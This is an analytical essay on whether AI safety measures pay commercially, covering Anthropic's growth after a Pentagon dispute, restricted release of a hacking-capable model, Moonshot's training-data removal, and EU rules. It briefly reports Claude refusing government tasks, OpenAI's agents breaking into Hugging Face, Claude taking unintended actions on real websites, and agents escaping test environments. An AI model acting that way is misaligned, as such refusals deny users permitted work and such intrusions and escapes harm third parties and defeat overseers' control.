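Trump gave his order at the end of February, so March is the first month that could show its effect, and it was Anthropic's best month. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026), written with the Anthropic investor Coatue, concluded that businesses had shrugged off the designation. Businesses clearly had not fled, but the March gain can be explained without a surge of trust. Anthropic's monthly gain had already risen by 2.1 points before the order, and another rise of that size would have produced a March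 gain of 7.0 points, more than the actual 6.2. Two earlier gains are very little to extrapolate from, however.

### Trust or better coding tools

Anthropic's supporters often credit its growth to its reputation for responsibility, but programmers' preference for Claude could also explain it. If so, growth should have started among engineers and before the Pentagon dispute, and it did. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) reports that sales were already surging when Trump gave his order, and that the software had become popular particularly as a programming assistant. In 2025, Cursor and GitHub Copilot alone accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualized revenue. Ramp found that Anthropic first overtook OpenAI in software, finance and professional services, the sectors that had adopted AI fastest.

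The growth of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is further evidence that business customers don't insist on a good safety record. In October 2026, the share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, a bigger gain than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given the company, then called xAI, a failing grade for safety. Kharazian attributes the gain to SpaceXAI's coding product and a popular agent, and says the company is following the same path as Anthropic.

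Trust could still play some role. A company deciding whether to let an agent edit its software cares whether the agent will follow instructions, and the same training can make a model both better behaved and a better programmer. Trust might also help indirectly, if researchers who care about safety join Anthropic and then build better coding tools. Spending data cannot separate these effects. Measuring the value of trust would require offering buyers the same model at the same price under different developers' names.

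In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused its best-known government customer and still had its fastest month of growth. This suggests that a company with a strong product can act on some principles and still grow. A developer with a weaker product, or one that depended on government for half its revenue, might not have survived the same decision.

### Selling Mythos to a few

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which it planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

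Anthropic gave up whatever other customers would have paid between April and June 9, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards. The lost revenue was probably smaller than it seems. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes frequent outages and usage limits that spring, because Anthropic lacked enough computing power for its existing customers. Offering a large new model to everyone would have left less computing power for its other products. Demand was also weaker than the publicity suggested. Kharazian later called business adoption of Fable 5 mediocre.

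The restriction also gave Anthropic another product to sell. In November, it released the same underlying model with different safeguards as Fable 5.2, for general use, and Mythos 5.2, for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Companies have long sold different versions of a product to charge customers according to their needs, but here the practice also reduces the number of people who can misuse the more dangerous version. The tool is more valuable to a bank's security team because most criminals lack it. Developers can rarely charge, as Anthropic can here, for a precaution that protects people who aren't their customers.

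The advantage does not last long. In August the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A developer that restricts a model gives defenders roughly that long to prepare.

Anthropic also suffered a loss it had not chosen when the Department of Commerce restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. The department later lifted the restrictions, but Mint reports that Anthropic warned investors that this could happen again and damage its reputation. A bank that had built its security work around Mythos would have seen that it needed a second supplier.

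Even ordinary safeguards can reduce goodwill toward a developer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But when the Washington appeals court later upheld the supply-chain designation, it cited cases of Claude refusing government tasks, even though Anthropic had resolved them.

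### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on October 23, 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

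This safety tax was small, and few of Moonshot's customers had reason to mind it. Most businesses want a model for coding or office work, and on December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models on one independent index. Security companies may have minded more, because defending a system takes many of the same skills as attacking it.

The method suits open models particularly well. Anyone who downloads a model can remove a filter that tells it to refuse, but they have to train a missing skill back in, which takes data and effort. Moonshot's new model still passes 81% of a hacking test, so it is very capable. It is less dangerous than it could have been, but far more dangerous than the company's last model.

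American developers often say they cannot slow down or add precautions because Chinese rivals would not do the same. Moonshot accepted a small sacrifice without waiting for American developers, which counts against the strongest form of this argument. But one precaution by one company is not a trend, and it cannot protect anyone from other open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Moonshot's decision is also weak evidence of what a developer would do if a precaution lowered its coding scores.

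### Whether accidents drive customers away

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 39.5% of businesses paid OpenAI in the last count before the incident. The share was 39.8% in August and 40.6% in October. Ramp's levels jumped after the spring, probably because it revised the series, so these figures should not be compared with the table above. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and that its annualized revenue from business customers doubled. In late August, Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reported, also from Ramp's data, that OpenAI was gaining ground with businesses, which were choosing models on performance, price and restrictions on their data.

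So the break-in did not lead to a visible loss of customers, though a small loss might not show in these figures. If the break-in had driven away 1% of OpenAI's business customers, its share would have fallen by only 0.4 points, less than it often moves in a month. OpenAI might also have grown faster without the break-in. Anthropic gained 2.4 points between the count before the break-in and October, twice as much as OpenAI, but it had already been growing faster than OpenAI for more than a year.

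On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by the government. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points that month to 44.8%. Businesses' spending on Anthropic's tokens rose by 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI's, but falling prices had been holding down spending since August.

Customers had little reason to react. The victim was Hugging Face, and a law firm using ChatGPT lost nothing. The firm also had no obviously safer provider to switch to, since Anthropic soon reported similar problems. In the spring, Anthropic's customers put up with outages that did hurt them, and the company still gained 3.8 points in April. An accident that destroyed customers' own data would be a much better test of their loyalty.

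### Which kinds of safety earn money

Demand is strongest for security that protects the buyer. To sell Claude to government agencies for sensitive work, Anthropic had to go through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for classified projects and obtain the government's highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified data. Private buyers have similar reasons to ask who can see their data and what happens if someone steals it.

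Companies also earn money from reliability, but as part of a better product. Customers who pay two and a half times as much for the most capable models are partly paying for fewer mistakes. Kharazian sees a limit to this in customer service, which grew from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October. A chatbot that answers simple questions may not need the most expensive model, and businesses told Ramp they were making cheaper models the default because those models were good enough.

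Limits on what customers may do with a model attract some buyers and repel others. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer over its firm limits on use, but gained considerable attention from consumers, most of whom pay little or nothing. A company developing a model for surveillance agencies could not expect to benefit from the same trade-off.

Precautions against catastrophe earn very little directly. Amodei may gain recruits or political goodwill by delaying a training run, but spending data show no sign that businesses will pay more for the delay. Developers can make money from such precautions when they come with something the buyer wants, as with Mythos, but a filter that blocks help with pathogens doesn't.

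### Making safety a condition of sale

Governments and large buyers can create demand for safety that the market lacks by refusing to buy from developers that skip a precaution. Even one large customer can affect more than its own purchases, because a developer that has paid for a safety test once can show the result to everyone. This requirement also reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful, since careless rivals cannot win the contract by offering a lower price.

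By contrast, Hegseth ordered on January 9, 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The order still permits tests of accuracy and security, but vendors can't use the contract to prohibit a lawful use they consider unsafe. Procurement rules reflect the buyer's priorities, which may not include other people's safety.

Private certification is less exposed to politics but usually checks less. In January 2025 Anthropic obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check that a company has a process for finding and dealing with risks, not that a particular model is safe. The certificate may reassure a purchasing department, but a well-organised company can pass without being especially careful. The insurers' standards for AI agents go further by requiring tests of the agents, but they concentrate on losses that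 a customer might claim for.

Whether or not customers want safety measures, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict sales of a model that breaks the rules and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

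Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October, so the largest fine it could face would be about $2.4 billion. The precaution in the worked example costs $5 billion, more than twice as much, so a company that considered only the fine might prefer to pay it. Losing access to European customers would be a much stronger threat.

The law may also miss some of the most dangerous work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments, and by October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, a developer could run a model internally for months before having to meet any of the conditions for selling it.
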